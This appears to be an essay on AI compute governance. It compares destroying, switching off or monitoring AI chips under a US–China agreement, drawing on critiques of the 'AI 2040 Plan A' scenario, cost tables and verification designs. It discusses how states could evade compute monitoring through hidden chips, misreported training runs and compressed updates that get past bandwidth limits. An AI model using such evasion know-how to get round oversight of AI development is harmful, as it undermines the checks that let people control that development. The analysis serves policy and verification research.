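
The measures above help each government check whether the other is complying, but a government also needs a reason to comply. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman raises this objection to *AI 2040*'s Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He notes that the plan's own writers give it a 3–15% chance of happening, depending on the writer, and put the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%.

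Inspectors can raise p in the formula above, but G and L depend on politics. A government that thinks superintelligence would give it lasting dominance will set G very high, and one that doubts the other side would respond will set L near zero. A high p also won't deter a government that decides to leave the agreement openly.

Friedman's strongest point is that Plan A attracts China by letting Chinese companies catch up, which is the concession Washington would be least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The choice between equal percentages and equal totals raises the same dispute over who gains, and no inspection method can resolve it.

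Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, focuses on the lack of rules for settling disagreements. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's datacentres would sit where the other could destroy them, and chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. According to the critique, the plan describes this threat in detail but includes almost nothing about how the two governments would decide which kinds of AI development to allow without carrying it out. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critique argues that a government would be unlikely to give a rival such power over its economy on those terms. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way.

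One of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The writer thought even the loose version, with open research and a mutual threat, was significantly better than no agreement. The critic answered that the looseness would stop governments from signing. That seems right, since a leader deciding whether to sign would ask what happens in the first dispute. But the objection applies much less to a destruction schedule, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on amounts, dates and penalties only once. After that, they would argue mostly about chips' serial numbers and wouldn't have to keep deciding which research is safe.

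Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines whether anybody would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American datacentres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its datacentres and race. Its losses from retaliating would be certain, immense and immediate. Retaliating would also leave China further behind in the race because, counting the chips that both countries had in protected storage, it would have about one-tenth of American computing power instead of about half. Forethought therefore worries that a president would hesitate for days, which might be too long.

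A staged schedule relies on a more believable threat. If B stops destroying its chips, A stops too, and A loses nothing by keeping valuable property. It can do this without bombing a datacentre or persuading Nvidia's shareholders to accept a loss. But the threat shrinks with every stage. A can hold back 90 units before the first stage and only 22.5 before the last. After the last stage, when a hidden stockpile matters most, A has nothing left to withhold. The two governments would need to replace the threat with some continuing benefit, such as a yearly allowance of new chips to replace failed ones, which each side would receive only while inspectors were satisfied.

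Destruction would also make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that it pauses improvements in AI software while the world's computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then failed, Forethought calculates, AI could improve itself about 25 times faster in 2033 than it would have without the plan, and about 600 times faster in 2040. After a 90% cut with no new production, two governments that fell out would start racing with a tenth of the chips they had before the cut. Forethought would prefer to stop building chips and datacentres first, partly because governments would be very reluctant to destroy them later. Any destruction agreement would face this reluctance, which grows as more datacentres are built.

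Friedman does not rule out cooperation, but he would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. He would add outside arbitration, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. He also notes that an American president could not order all this alone, since companies own the chips, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims and the Senate must consent to treaties. A staged schedule is compatible with most of his list, but not with reversibility, because destroying a chip is permanent. The nearest equivalent would be a long first stage in which both sides switched off a few per cent of their chips, let inspectors count them for several months and destroyed only a token number.

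Kokotajlo has moved in a similar direction. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he favours having the United States regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which depends heavily on it. In the model, A could take a modest first step of this kind by destroying 5 units before B had promised anything, which would reduce its lead only from 5:1 to 4.75:1. But unlike a regulation, which Congress could repeal if China declined the invitation, the destruction could not be reversed.

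## Destroying chips compared with switching them off or monitoring their use

Destroying a working chip makes sense only if a cheaper restriction would fail. Inspectors could instead confirm that the chip stays switched off, or let it run and check what it computes. The evidence for choosing among these options consists of cost estimates, scenarios and a few prototypes.

### What destruction would cost

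A great advantage of destroying chips is that the effect lasts after inspections end. When inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, the SS-20 missiles had already been destroyed, and Russia had to build a new missile to break the treaty. Similarly, if a chip agreement collapsed after three years, each side would have to manufacture replacements for the chips it had destroyed, whereas sealed or monitored chips would be ready for other work within days.

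The cost of that advantage depends on the price of replacement chips. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro servers work out to about $17,700 per H100e. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or $35,000 per chip. The table uses these as the low and high prices, counting each Colossus chip as one H100e.

The last column is a rough update. If the stock kept doubling every nine months, it grew about 2.5-fold during 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. Together, these trends would raise the bill by about three-quarters.

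| Country | Chips destroyed | Replacement cost, end of 2025 | Replacement cost, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | $130–260 billion | $230–460 billion |
| United States | 90% | $240–470 billion | $420–830 billion |
| China | 50% | $18–35 billion | $31–62 billion |
| China | 90% | $32–63 billion | $56–110 billion |

Destroying half the American stock would cost roughly 1% of a year's US economic output. This estimate is too high because many of the chips are worn or outdated and worth less than new ones, but it leaves out the buildings and power lines that would stand idle and the fall in the share prices of companies that depend on AI.

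Lost rent is another way to measure the same cost. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion in 2025 from a fleet that averaged perhaps 550,000 H100e, or about $9,000 per H100e. At that rate, half the American stock at the end of 2025 would have earned around $70 billion a year. This isn't an additional loss on top of the chips' price, because that price already reflects what buyers expect to earn from them.

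### Switching chips off

A verified shutdown would cost the same $70 billion a year while it lasted, but the owners would still have their chips at the end. It would also suit governments that wanted to test each other's good faith before doing anything permanent.

A shutdown is easiest to check when it covers a whole site. The operator could remove a section of the heavy conductors that feed each computer hall, and inspectors could seal the gap and lock the removed parts away. A site with 100,000 H100s normally draws about 140 megawatts. If the lights and pumps needed 1 megawatt, restarting 1% of the chips would more than double the reading on the main meter. A partial shutdown would be much harder to check. If half the racks were allowed to run, for example, inspectors would need a trusted meter for every rack.

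At the staffing and salaries used earlier, guarding the chips at 150 American sites would take 3,750 inspectors and cost $300 million to $490 million a year, less than 1% of what half the chips are worth. But the inspectors would have to stay for as long as the agreement lasted.

The greater danger of only switching chips off is that a government could expel the guards, reconnect the power and have its full computing power back within days. The parties could slow this down by storing the power supplies or network switches in a third country. The government would then have to replace them first, which would add weeks or months, depending on how many spares it had hidden.

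The chips also lose value while they are switched off. If prices keep falling by 30% a year, a chip that spends four years under seal will be worth about a quarter of its original price. In a long agreement, destroying chips therefore costs little more than shutting them down. A halt in production would change this, because old chips would hold their value if nobody could buy newer ones.

Under the MIRI draft agreement, owners must power off their chips unless inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. An army that didn't want monitoring equipment in its datacentre could therefore refuse it and leave the chips off. Because chips stay off by default, the agreement could also start before the monitoring technology was ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacentres down and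 relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow the datacentres to turn back on.

### Plan A's monitored sites

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most developed case for keeping the chips running. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six writers include Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who have both also argued for destroying chips. In the scenario, a 2029 deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

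Under the plan Astral Codex Ten describes, chip factories, chip buyers and datacentres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need permission. Datacentres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely, although cruder off-switches might have to do at first.

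Monitoring chips would be far cheaper than destroying them. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new datacentre. For a site the size of Colossus in March 2025, the added cost would be $7 million to $70 million.

The plan's inspectors would not see every chip. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, says they would track 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites", the same share Scott Alexander gives. Rodriguez and Cox's figure of 99% is the share of chips in datacentres big enough to declare, and a country could still lie about some of those.

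Plan A involves destruction as a threat. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal broke down, the datacentres built since it was signed should be destroyed, returning both countries to roughly where they had started. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country's datacentres would be within the other's reach.

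Without that threat, the chips would become more dangerous every year. Forethought points out that a country leaving the deal would already have the hardware, so it could gain a big advantage almost instantly by using the software methods the deal had banned. More companies and countries would also become able to do this during the 2030s.

### Checking what a chip computes

Monitored use requires inspectors to verify a claim about what the chips are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples: that a datacentre is running only finished models, that it is running one particular model that has passed safety tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering company that builds equipment for these checks.

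Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit less extreme than shutting off the chips requires verifying how computing power is allocated. If governments banned only large training runs, a company could still train on chips that the auditors don't know about, or misreport a training run as something else. Lifland also warns that if a pause delays training runs but lets software research continue, better methods will accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes. Destroying chips would slow that research too, because developers test new methods on the same chips.

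The technical designs try to do the checking without trusting either side's processors. One version works like this:

1. Inspectors fit a tap to every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world.
2. Each tap computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive the signed hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the matching data.
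4. The owner loads that data into an isolated facility, which repeats the computation and reports only whether it matches what the owner declared.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) developed the first two steps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The later steps follow *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, in which the owner stores the original data because it contains business secrets and customers' information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, separates the equipment that records the evidence from the equipment that evaluates it, so that each side can build the simple, security-critical parts itself.

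Random checks work well against large violations. If inspectors rerun one job in 1,000, a side that runs 3,000 forbidden jobs has a 5% chance of escaping all the checks. A big training run needs far more than 3,000 jobs if the rules keep each job small.

Slow cables would provide a second barrier. Training across many racks means sending huge updates between them, whereas a rack answering users' questions sends mostly text. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. But developers can compress the updates and send them less often. Covenant-72B's developers shrank theirs 146-fold and sent one only every 30 steps. If that worked for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps, each five minutes of computation would need about 45 minutes of sending, so the limit would slow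 training about tenfold instead of stopping it. Covenant-72B is far smaller than the leading models, and nobody knows how well the method works at their size.

Most designs begin with the claim that a datacentre is only running finished models, because it is the easiest of Amodo's three claims to check. Lui (2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into verifying this claim in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder but would let some training continue.

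Running finished models can also speed up AI development, since AI agents write code and generate training data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore sort computing work by its purpose. In their scheme, a company logs and classifies every job and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that, with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even for such a company.

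That estimate is for American companies under domestic rules. A government cheating on a treaty could do more, for example by ordering staff to lie to the auditors.

### How ready the technology was in late 2026

Perrigo (2026), in the August TIME report *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people working on this as a small group of engineers. They have gained some influential support. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

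Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated computations to monitor a single rack of Nvidia H200s. It is also working on memory wipes, which would stop a rack from accumulating the results of secret training. In an early test, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched, so the method is not yet practical.

The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, attacks the monitoring equipment there and publishes the results, including failures. This is the more informative project for a treaty because a monitoring system that works when everyone cooperates may still be easy to cheat.

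In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya says engineers have mostly agreed on what a first working version should include. Owners would declare their work, and inspectors would check it using both devices added to existing datacentres and a separate cluster that can send out very little data. The summary of Plan A gives one to two years for developing the technology. Governments would then have to manufacture the devices, agree that neither side had tampered with them and install them in hundreds of buildings.

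Technology for monitoring chip use is at a much earlier stage than the seals, cameras and shredders needed for the other two options. The American stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 83,000 racks of Blackwell chips, and Amodo's pilot covers one rack. If the United States and China signed an agreement in early 2027, they could verify a shutdown or start shredding chips within months, but could not rely on monitoring their use. They could combine the options over time by switching chips off first, destroying the agreed share, and restarting the rest as monitoring equipment arrived.

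### The surveillance objection

Several critics said Plan A's rules would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules fall on chip factories, cloud companies and datacentres, and resemble US controls on drugs such as Xanax. Drug makers and pharmacies have to register, keep records and accept inspections, but most other people hardly notice. On this view, the chip industry would go from about average regulation to being among the most regulated 5% of American industries.

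Phones and laptops would be exempt. Astral Codex Ten's test, that a device cheaper than a $40,000 H100 doesn't contain one, is too simple because some AI developers use gaming cards that cost far less. But many weak chips are a poor substitute for a few strong ones. By the plan's estimate, training one leading model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, the plan might limit their sale or require makers to redesign the chips.

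The reply also notes that the Trump administration introduced stricter paperwork in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers had to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, make sure those customers checked their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. Few people complained, which shows that the critics were inconsistent but not that the rules are harmless.

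Astral Codex Ten concedes that the plan would cause one real loss of freedom, because companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also raises the concern that a less idealistic government might adopt this ban but drop the plan's requirement that companies publish their research.

Krueger sees destruction as a way to avoid surveillance altogether. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, he objects to a documentary that offers only two choices, "Lock It Down" (the government spies on everyone) or "Let It Rip" (terrorists get AI). He argues that getting rid of the chips and their factories would avoid both.

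This is right about monitoring what chips compute, but searching for undeclared chips would be at least as intrusive as under Plan A. After a 90% cut, a hidden warehouse of chips would matter far more than in a world full of monitored chips, so governments would have a stronger reason to search buildings and question engineers.

### If 5% of the chips are hidden

Suppose a country starts with 100 units of computing power and hides 5. The table compares how much it could use for unrestricted AI development under each option. The figure for monitored use includes another 5.7 of the 95 declared units, which the country could gain by exploiting the 6% error that Dean and Larsen estimate.

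| Option | While the agreement holds | Soon after an open break |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of declared chips | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Switch off 90% of declared chips | 14.5 | 100 |
| Monitor all declared chips | 10.7 | 100 |

While the agreement holds, monitoring leaves a cheater with the least computing power for banned work, because chips that survive a destruction agreement can be used for anything. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and hides 5 of them. If each side destroyed half its declared chips, that country would still have 52.5 units to use as it liked. Each side would have to destroy 94% of its declared chips to restrict the country as tightly as monitoring with a 6% error.

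The order reverses if a country openly breaks the agreement. The country that had destroyed its chips would still have 14.5 units, and the others would have 100. After a shutdown, the country that reconnected its chips first could also gain a large temporary lead. If it had 100 units running and its rival, which started with 20, was running 2, the lead would be 50 to 1 until the rival reconnected its chips.

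The better choice therefore depends on how likely the agreement is to collapse. If *q* is the chance of collapse, the average under monitoring is

10.7(1 − q) + 100q

which exceeds 14.5 once *q* is above about 4%. Plan A's writers put the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48%. On this crude measure, a 90% cut is much safer than monitoring, even if the monitoring works as well as Dean and Larsen hope.

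The measure does not count several advantages of monitoring. The years before a collapse might be long enough for researchers to make AI safer, and they would have 95 units to work with instead of about 10. The threat to destroy datacentres might deter a country from breaking the agreement, and if it did so anyway, destroying them might remove much of the computing power. Hidden chips would also face stronger competition, because an honest rival of the same size would have 100 monitored units against the country's 5 hidden ones, compared with only 10 after a 90% cut.

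Switching chips off never restricts computing power more than destroying them would, and it restricts much less after a party breaks the agreement. Its advantage is that the chips can be used again. This matters most in the first year or two, when the chips are still valuable and the monitoring equipment is not ready.
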